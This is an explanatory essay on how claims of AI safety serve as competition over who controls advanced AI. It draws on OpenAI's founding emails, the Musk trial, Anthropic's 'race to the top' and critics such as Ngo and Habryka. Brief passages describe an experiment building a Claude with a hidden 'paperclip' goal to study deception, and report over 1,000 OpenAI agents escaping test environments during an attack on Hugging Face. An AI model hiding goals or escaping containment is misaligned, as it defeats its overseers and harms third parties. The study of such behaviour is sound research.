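# AI safety caution as competition over who is trusted to control advanced AI

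## How developers came to compete on being the responsible one

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Several of the best known, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were founded by people who believed that advanced AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that they would handle it more responsibly than the people already building it. Most of these founders hope for or fear the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ.

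A developer's claim to be the responsible one can express caution, but it can also help the company attract staff and money and gain a say over the technology. People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether the caution or these benefits matter more. Much of the early history is now public because two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, ended up on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

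### DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

The chain of foundings starts with DeepMind, a research company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*) and Google later bought. According to Windows Central, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has said that DeepMind planned to use Google's lead in the field to work on safeguards. He said OpenAI's founders wrecked that plan because they did not trust Hassabis with so much power. Kokotajlo was not among those founders, so his account is second-hand, but emails from the time support what he said about their distrust.

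In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the released correspondence. Anyone who accepts that AI cannot be prevented can regard starting another AI company as a cautious act, because the question left open is who leads.

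A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the new venture's technology and use it for the good of the world. The plan was meant to keep AGI out of one company's hands, but when it wasn't obvious what was good for the world, five people of Altman's choosing would decide: Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

In December 2015, OpenAI publicly announced itself as a non-profit that hoped to become a leading institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Within days, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, asked who would get to define the good outcome, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reposted.

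The founders knew that the message would help them hire. While they drafted the announcement, Musk told Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to move the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, which he thought was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. On launch day, with DeepMind reportedly preparing large counteroffers, Altman said the recruits felt that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Founders who used the mission to recruit could also believe in it, and Musk's dread of DeepMind seems sincere. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

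### The 2017 dispute over control

Within two years the founders had come to have the same fear about one another. By mid-2017 they had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than they first thought. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough. The founders agreed that a non-profit could not raise that much and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), which published its emails with Musk while he was suing it, Musk demanded a majority of the equity, the chief executive role and absolute control. In his own email of September 2017, which is milder, he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and outlined a board of about sixteen on which he would hold a quarter of the influence.

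Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They noted that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They disagreed because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it, and a resignation would no longer restrain anyone. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

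This argument concerns what a structure permits, whatever Musk's character, and it would apply equally to Altman or to Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote it. They came close to saying so in the same email, where they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments, asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their own decisions. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who advised OpenAI, recorded that Altman, too, had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

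OpenAI was a defendant when it selected these emails, redacted parts of them and added its own commentary, so they need careful reading. Musk's message confirms that he wanted control at the start, but it also supports his claim that he meant to give it up.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a Financial Times commentary from September 2026, Madhumita Murgia writes that a group of OpenAI employees left in 2021 to form Anthropic because they believed AI needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI. She says Anthropic has since presented itself as a custodian of safe AI, focused on both social purpose and profit.

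According to OpenAI, Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023. The clearest expression of distrust in this case came a year later, when Musk sued OpenAI and cast himself as the defender of its original safety mission. OpenAI replied that he wanted to hold back a competitor for xAI's benefit, and both descriptions could be accurate.

For Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, the link is more of an inference. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous accounts, given to Bloomberg, that he and Sutskever had disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI products and what to do about possible public harm. It seems likely that the dispute had something to do with Sutskever's departure and the name he gave the new company, but it does not prove his motives for either.

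### How the Musk trial ended

Musk's suit accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. It reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had not thought AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty with testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever, and pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) said the central fight was over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

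The jury never reached that question. On 18 May, after about two hours, nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Under the verdict form, jurors were to stop once they found a claim out of time. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal review, concludes that the court has neither endorsed nor condemned OpenAI's commercial turn.

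Musk said he would appeal, though he had filed no formal notice by the time of Mondaq's review. The dispute began over who could be trusted with AGI, but his remaining claims are mainly about competition. They have gone to mediation, and Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about them because competition in AI is so fierce. In a separate antitrust suit, Musk's companies allege that OpenAI and Apple colluded to protect their positions. Apple settled in September 2026, and a Texas court has set OpenAI's trial for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

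### Why control of advanced AI seems worth competing for

Whoever owned a system that could do nearly all intellectual work would have an almost unlimited supply of skilled labour. The owner could use some of that labour to build better AI, which would widen their lead. If the lead grew large enough, rivals could no longer catch up, and the owner could set terms for everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage".

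In July 2017 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that with enough funding the founders had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", and he listed an overwhelming hardware advantage among the company's needs. Six months later Elon Musk, another co-founder, warned that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Sam Altman has since compared the pull of AGI to a "ring of power". Money is also at stake. AP put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion at the time of the verdict, and Greg Brockman disclosed at trial that his share was worth about $30 billion.

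The argument depends on the lead lasting. If competitors can copy an advance within months, being first is much less of an advantage, and no developer has yet turned a lead into anything like the control that the founders feared. But believing that a lead could bring such control is enough to shape behaviour. A founder who expects one winner to control advanced AI has reason to want a trustworthy one, and founders usually trust themselves most.

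### Being "most trusted" and being "safe enough"

Economists call something a positional good when its value depends on having more of it than others. Being the most trusted AI developer resembles being top of the class, which only one pupil can be, and a company can get there either by becoming safer or by having a rival who looks worse. Being safe enough is more like passing a driving test, because every developer could meet an agreed standard. Murgia describes the present contest in comparative terms, with each company believing that it should be entrusted with powerful AI because its rival is flawed.

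Positional competition is effort spent on ranking above rivals rather than on the quality the rank is supposed to reflect, as when a restaurant courts the judges of a "best in town" prize and neglects its kitchen. Comparing developers can still be useful. If one developer really will control AGI, it matters a great deal which one most deserves to, and competing for rank may push companies to actually become safer. The problem arises when a company can rank highly without having the quality the rank is supposed to reflect.

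How easily that happens depends on what outsiders can observe. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing, so any kind of actor can make it. Every used-car seller, for example, can say that the engine is sound. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for another kind of actor to copy. If the seller offers to pay for all repairs for two years, that is a costly signal, because the same offer would ruin someone selling a bad car.

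Altman's testimony about 2017 illustrates the difference. Musk told his co-founders that he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The assurance did little to bind him. Signing the contract would have been better evidence of his intentions, because it would have been a burden mainly if he meant to stay in charge. Musk's email confirms the assurance, but the only evidence for the refusal is the word of Altman, his opponent in the case. OpenAI later pledged to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and to assist it instead, which likewise demands little of OpenAI until such a project appears.

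Self-certification means that a developer sets its own safety standard and either judges whether it meets that standard or chooses who does. OpenAI's first plans included self-certification. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board with two outsiders whom the board would elect. This rule could restrain a reckless employee, but it gave nobody outside the company a way to restrain the board. It also left the founders to decide what Lin had asked about, who defines the good outcome.

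### Sincerity, safety and power

In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a plan for OpenAI's next three years. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, put increasing effort into safety, give governments advice they could trust, and "be perceived as" a place that served the research community. Critics can cite this as proof that virtue was a strategy, while defenders can point to Brockman's remark in the same passage that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. The two readings are compatible, since he could have seen safety as a competitive advantage and also cared about it for its own sake.

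Private writing helps to show whether a developer's people believe what they say, and so does their behaviour when honesty is against their interests. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Karl Herbst, 2026) quotes this remark as evidence that the fear is not a sales pitch. A public post is weaker evidence than a private email, but Musk's messages from 2016 suggest that this fear is old and that at least some of it is real.

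How safely a developer acts depends on what it builds and how it tests, guards and releases it, whatever its motives. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted, warned Musk that publishing AI research openly, which OpenAI's founders were then promoting as a safeguard, might increase the danger. Sutskever conceded to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AGI approached, but said that sharing everything was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Open publication could have been unsafe even if everyone in the exchange was sincere. A cynic might also run a careful company for fear of lawsuits.

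A developer's claim to be the responsible one gains it power if the claim helps it win recruits, capital, influence over government and the final decision. Researchers who joined OpenAI in 2015 partly because they believed it was in the right strengthened it, whether or not they were correct. Whether a company is safe, whether its founders are sincere and whether it gains power are separate questions, but people often infer the answer to one from another. They conclude that a company is safe because its founders mean what they say, or that the founders are lying because the company profits.

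Sincere concern about safety may even intensify the competition for power. Herbst argues that the chief executives do not trust one another and that each "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". Someone who sincerely expects a rival to do worse has a moral reason not to give way, while someone who used safety only as a slogan could settle for a good share of the market. A former Anthropic researcher whom Murgia interviewed said that this expectation, along with hubris, is part of what keeps the companies going.

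## The case for a cautious developer at the frontier

Anthropic's founders started the company to build advanced AI although they feared it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains the choice with a theory he calls the "race to the top", in which a careful developer at the frontier pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such a company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without one. He added that the theory does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

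The theory rests on four premises: powerful AI will come anyway, developers differ in how careful they are, safety research needs the most capable models, and a leading company can change how others behave.

### Why build it at all

Altman put the first premise to Musk in 2015, and Anthropic stated it more reluctantly in 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It admitted that its forecast of rapid progress could be wrong, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

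At Davos in January 2026, Amodei gave a more specific reason, saying that slowing down was impossible because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, describes a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all developers held back, but any developer that holds back alone loses. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has answered that companies worried about their own unreleased models need nobody's permission to slow down. Clark replied that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) noted that he did not say what it slowed, when or for how long.

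The premise is partly self-fulfilling, because it is a prediction about what other developers will do, and they are making the same prediction. That doesn't make it false, since one company's withdrawal won't stop the others if several companies and at least one foreign state are going to continue regardless.

The second premise, that developers differ in care, is easier to accept. Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train and test their models, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. If so, it matters who builds the most capable systems. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, compared the situation to racing through a minefield, where a careful developer could set off a mine by hurrying or let a careless developer get there first by moving too slowly.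 Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal stake in the argument.

An experiment at Anthropic in 2023 shows why safety researchers want capable models. Evan Hubinger's team planned to build a version of Claude, the company's AI model, with one goal its users knew about and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. They could have learned little from a model too weak to deceive anyone. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, which described the project, reported that Anthropic believed it could not lead on safety through theory and papers alone and had to build advanced models.

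But the experiment needed access to a capable model, which a researcher can have without working for a company that builds one. Amodei now wants developers to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's. If that works, outsiders could do some of the research that once seemed to require a frontier company, without founding another one. However, developers currently decide who gets in and what they may do there, so an outsider's research depends on the goodwill of the company it might embarrass.

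### How care might spread

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a company that is careful only with its own models does nothing about the models others build. Amodei and his colleagues describe several ways its care could spread.

A cautious developer can influence its rivals through imitation. It adopts a practice, shows that it is workable, and makes rivals look worse until they match it. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 2023, a set of published rules linking the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it says it will have. Amodei hoped it would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reported in 2024. This fits the theory, but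 the British government also put pressure on leading developers by asking them to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy is also much easier than following it when a profitable model is ready for release.

A quicker case came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Altman called this a great idea and said "we will do the same", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Here too there is a second explanation, which is that OpenAI badly needed outsiders to vouch for it after more than 1,000 of its agents escaped their test environments that summer during the attack on Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. Altman's statement was also only a promise, so the access OpenAI actually grants will be better evidence.

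Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible, since a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. DeepMind's reported counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits are a less encouraging precedent, because a rival that loses staff over safety could offer more money instead of changing its practices.

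**Customers.** A bank that worries about leaks might choose the developer with better security, and other developers would then have to improve theirs. Amodei says a similar dynamic sometimes occurs with customers but gives no example. The effect may be weaker than in recruitment, because customers will pay to protect themselves from harm, but a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon benefits everyone, including people who buy from a less careful company.

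A law can force careless developers to take the precautions that careful ones already take, which also removes the commercial disadvantage of being careful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315). The company wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He also said that Anthropic's peers had come to agree with positions it had advocated for years.

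A developer's influence over the law can also lower the standard the law sets. In autumn 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, argued that it would override too much state law in exchange for too little. He also said its risk thresholds, $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, were too high to cover the Hugging Face attack. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came from Californian law and that the company was revising the language on state powers. The draft would also have let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz conceded that this was a big improvement, but still judged the bill weaker overall than the FRONTIER bill on which it was modelled.

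Clark's point about collective action shows the limits of leading by example. A rival can copy a safety document, a testing method or an evaluator programme and stay in the race, but a long pause would risk its position. The pressures that Amodei describes should therefore spread safety practices much more easily when they do little harm to a developer's competitive position. Amodei seems to accept this, since he now asks for laws on the pace of development instead of relying on Anthropic to set an example by slowing down.

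### "You can't do safety from second place"

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Afterwards, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces Calvin's complaint, which does not name the speaker. Seating charts in Mowshowitz's *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* show that Amodei and his co-founder Tom Brown both attended. Amodei's recorded remarks to reporters that day were milder. According to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026), he repeated Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins, and added that if everyone worked together "we can win safe".

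Calvin included the remark in a list of nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei sent a long reply in October, mostly listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. He agreed that the "second place" comment and two other items could have been handled better, and he took responsibility for them. But he stood by the reasoning behind the comment, writing that the forces that drive the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the ...".

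Several companies can be at the frontier at once, so being there doesn't require being first. In November, Amodei wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Taken literally, then, the "second place" remark is wrong by Amodei's own account. Anthropic's history also counts against it, because the best-documented success of the race to the top came when the company was well behind first place. When Anthropic published the RSP, it was, in TIME's description, the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the frontier developers, and its larger rivals still followed with policies of their own.

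A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that a company that falls too far behind may lose the researchers, money and political attention that make its example influential. Nobody has shown how much influence a developer gains by moving from second place to first, or whether the gain is worth the extra speed. If the gain is small, the theory supports staying near the frontier but gives little reason to compete for the lead.

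### Who else can use the argument

Most of the argument applies equally to every developer. If AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, the same is true for OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. If safety research needs frontier models, any company with a safety team has a reason to build them. If the leader sets norms, every developer that trusts its own norms has a reason to lead. OpenAI made much the same case in its 2018 charter, three years before Anthropic existed, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

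The premise that some developers are more careful than others is the only one that could favor one developer over another, and each developer counts itself among the more careful. Founders who believe they are unusually careful may be right, but so many believe it that an outsider can learn almost nothing from the belief. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument therefore still needs independent evidence that Anthropic is the more careful company.

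Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks the damage goes further. In a debate reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but said that a safety-minded company's decision to build AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The YouTuber Rob Miles replied that Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. If Shapira is right, this effect would work against the race to the top, because a company's good reputation would make AI development as a whole more respectable. It's hard to say how large the effect is, because investors wanted to fund AI for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's approval.

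The case doesn't require a developer to be uniquely trustworthy, but being better than the next company isn't always enough either. In a hypothetical example, four developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34%. A fifth developer with a 5% chance would lower the total risk to about 31% if it replaced one of the four, but would raise it to about 38% if it joined them, even though it would be the safest of the five.

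The newcomer's entry can still be justified if it makes the others safer. To bring the total back to 34%, its example would have to cut each rival's risk from 10% to about 8.8%, or further if its arrival makes everyone hurry. This is why the race to the top matters so much to Anthropic's case. A careful company may reduce the risk just by taking business, staff and computing power away from a careless one, but if it mainly adds to the competition, it has to make its rivals safer by enough to offset the extra speed and the extra developer.

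### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

The most serious charge that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development concerns their earlier work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders of Anthropic published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Readers could infer that spending more would probably produce a better model.

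Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand specialised chips that Microsoft was about to supply. Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before a more reckless company caught up. This reasoning resembled the later case for Anthropic.

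Some of the group's safety work also sped up AI development. In 2017 Amodei and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They meant it to make systems do what people want. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people would use. Every large developer adopted this safety technique, as one would expect from a race to the top, and it made their products easier to sell.

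The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all backed the GPT-3 plan, so OpenAI might well have gone ahead without Amodei. Critics answer that the field was less eager than this implies. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models rely on, but its leaders did not commit to scaling it up until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors also did not spend heavily until ChatGPT came out. On that evidence, a more hesitant OpenAI might have delayed the race by a few years, though this can't be tested.

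By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had finished training the first Claude, but Amodei held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The magazine estimated that the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

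Supporters can cite this as proof that one company's restraint achieves very little. Critics can point out that ChatGPT descended from models that Anthropic's founders had helped build. Both are right, because the defence that others would have done it anyway gets stronger with time. By late 2022 several companies knew that large language models worked, so holding one back gave the world a few months at most. In 2019 few people were convinced, and the first convincing demonstration probably mattered much more than the second or third. The defence is therefore reasonable for the release of Claude but much weaker for the rush to build GPT-3.

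The defence also has a problem when many people use it at once. An engineer can reason that OpenAI will fill the job anyway, and an investor can reason that a famous founder will find the money elsewhere. Each may be right about their own decision. But if everyone who worries about AI reasons this way, they all take part, and nobody learns what would have happened if they had all refused.

By March 2024 Anthropic was no longer holding back from releasing frontier models. That month it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Any case for the company now has to account for the competitive pressure its own models create.

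### What would count against the theory

The theory is hard to disprove because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. If rivals improve, supporters can credit Anthropic, and if they don't, supporters can say rivals would have been even worse without it. Some observations should still make a fair-minded supporter less confident.

If leading makes the race to the top much more powerful, other developers should copy Anthropic faster when it is ahead than they did in 2023, when it was the underdog, and they should copy more demanding practices. Embedded evaluators are a good test. If OpenAI gives outsiders the access that Altman promised, including access to findings that could delay a release, that would support the theory in a way a published policy cannot. If developers keep copying documents and announcements while the more demanding practices stay at Anthropic, competition is spreading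 only the appearance of care.

The reasons rivals give for changing also matter. If OpenAI had tightened its controls only after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, or only when a law required it, the accident or the law would explain the change. Recruits' exit conversations and internal company messages could show whether Anthropic's example made a difference, much as the emails from the Musk lawsuit showed what OpenAI's founders thought of DeepMind.

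If a leader's good example spreads, its bad example should too. The third version of Anthropic's RSP dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. If rivals now loosen their own policies and cite Anthropic's, that would confirm that a leader influences the industry but undermine the claim that this influence makes the industry safer. If rivals instead keep stricter rules and Anthropic feels obliged to restore its own, the race to the top would be working, but with another developer in the lead.

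## The case that claims of trustworthiness are bids for power

Some critics of safety-minded developers share the developers' fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and accept that most people at these companies mean well. But they expect anyone whose plan depends on being the trustworthy one to end up fighting for control, and they doubt that good intentions will do much to prevent it.

### Ngo on structural power-seeking

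Richard Ngo wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) while working at OpenAI, but it is mainly about the wider AI safety community. He first claims that this community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, withholding research and models from the public, recruiting students, and favoring people who worry about AI when hiring and awarding grants.

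Ngo thought the AI safety community sought power more than most advocacy groups do. Its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that disaster is close and that they are responsible for preventing it, and concentrate on persuading elites. He did not call seeking power selfish or even mistaken, since nobody can get much done without some of it.

He left out motives because outsiders cannot see them. Someone who wants power to prevent a catastrophe and someone who simply wants power will both raise money, hire allies and court ministers.

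His second claim is that the world defends itself against people who gather power. When someone proposes a policy, others look at who would gain from it, even if the argument for it is good. Ngo thought this was sensible because people often invent arguments afterwards to justify taking power. In the comments he applied the point to regulation, saying that most safety proposals would make AI safety people the judges of which models are allowed. Even if such a rule might prevent a disaster, outsiders would notice that the people proposing it would also be the judges. Ngo listed several kinds of backlash that had already occurred, including criticism of billionaire funding and a movement to speed up AI that had formed around open-source models.

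His third claim is that these strategies will become more of a gamble. If AI keeps growing in importance, money, time and contacts invested in it now will bring far more power later. But as more people realise this, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, and safety advocates may lose to them. Later events support this prediction, as Anthropic's opponents included the US Defense Department by 2026.

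Ngo recommended working on legitimacy, by informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also wanted safety advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will start to worry as the evidence accumulates. In a later addition, he warned that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that things go well will see others as threats to the plan and try to control them. That provokes resistance, which makes more control seem necessary. He suggested instead making contributions that will help if the rest of the world cooperates.

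A frontier developer would find this last piece of advice hard to follow. If it believes the outcome depends on its staying near the front, almost any setback to the company will look like a danger to the world.

### What Ngo's readers replied

Several readers objected to Ngo's argument because of his employer, OpenAI. One wrote that the company was trying to acquire drastically more power than any other company ever had, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop it. Ngo added a note saying that AGI companies were strongly power-seeking too, but that most people already took this for granted. The objection suggests that his argument applies better to developers, though it does not refute it. A developer that people trust can gain money, staff and possession of the technology itself, whereas a campaign group that wins a new law gains some influence.

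Others thought the definition was too broad because it counts someone who attends a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy as seeking power. One reader doubted that AI safety was any more power-seeking than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo replied that he had compared it only with "most other advocacy groups" and had given reasons for the difference. Neither side measured how much these groups seek power, so the comparison remains an impression, but the rest of Ngo's argument doesn't depend on it.

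The second claim drew a more substantial reply. The Gates Foundation is rich, shapes technology and lobbies governments, so the world evidently tolerates some kinds of power-seeking, but environmentalists were bound to meet resistance because they make polluters pay. On this view, people oppose AI safety measures because they stand to lose from them, and the safety community would change little by being humbler. Ngo conceded that some clash with the accelerationists was likely, but argued that the community's attacks on open-source AI had helped turn scattered anonymous posters into an organised political force.

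A later review of the post argued that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue from becoming partisan in American politics. The reviewer accepted his facts but called his advice basically irrelevant.

Readers also disagreed over whether it matters who receives the power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had discussed using a safe AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, which Ngo thought came close to taking over the world. Another participant answered that MIRI would become powerful if it did this alone, but not if it asked the US government to do it. Ngo replied that people will resist either way, because it is very hard to prove that you are gathering power for the right reasons. He may be right about how people react, but who receives the power still matters to anyone deciding whether they should resist. A developer that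 asks for a public regulator with authority over it is giving up some power, unless it expects to control the regulator.

### Habryka on "we are the good guys"

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which used to provide an office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risks. In January 2023, he and a colleague explained to the office's users why they were closing it, in messages later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. One of his worries was that Anthropic's plan, as he understood it, amounted to saying "we are the good guys", doing a lot of work on capabilities to earn a seat at the table, and then being more careful and reasonable than the others there.

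Habryka said such a plan was not bound to fail but relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He felt only slightly better able to judge their character than the character of FTX's leaders, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed two months earlier. Many people in his circle had thought well of FTX's founder, who was later convicted of fraud. Without trust in its leaders, Habryka wrote, supporting Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

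He was not accusing Anthropic of fraud, but he knew many of the people involved, had just seen his community misjudge a similar group, and still could not tell, so strangers should find it harder. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, people who followed Anthropic closely could not agree on why it built advanced models. One thought it did so partly for research but mostly for influence over the other companies. Another said the discussion had missed a third possibility, that Anthropic wanted to reach advanced AI first.

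On the charitable account, a careful company makes the AI race safer by joining it. If Habryka's objection is right, outsiders will clearly see the added competition early on, but they won't be able to test whether the company delivers the promised benefit until it has enough influence to do so, and by then it will also be harder to stop.

### Ruthenis on cheap and costly responsibility

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, set out a harsher model in early 2026. In his view, a frontier laboratory as a whole behaves as though it wanted only power and better AI. Its many responsible habits, such as safety research, internal policies and public support for regulation, do affect what it does, he wrote, but when one of them seriously conflicts with its growth, it will be "bent or discarded every time".

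Ruthenis thinks many staff, and perhaps the leaders, believe what they say. In his account, the laboratory funds safety projects because they take a small share of its budget, and the staff who run them reasonably feel they are doing good. When a project or promise becomes expensive, somebody finds a reason why dropping it is responsible. Those who cannot accept the reason resign or lose their jobs. He cites the departures from OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's changes to its RSP, and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people and did not get the computing power the company had promised.

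This view leads to a sharper prediction than the charitable account. If concern for safety guides a company's main decisions, the company should sometimes give up something it badly wants, such as a large contract or an early release. Ruthenis expects this will never happen, however many smaller precautions the company takes.

One commenter agreed with much of this but said that laboratories protect their schedules more than their budgets. They will give up 5% of their computing power more readily than accept a delay, and good researchers can achieve a lot with 5%. He added that OpenAI seems to have lost more goodwill by breaking its promise to the Superalignment team than it gained by making it. A company carefully pursuing only its own interests would have promised less or kept its word, so some of what looks like ruthless strategy may be disorganisation.

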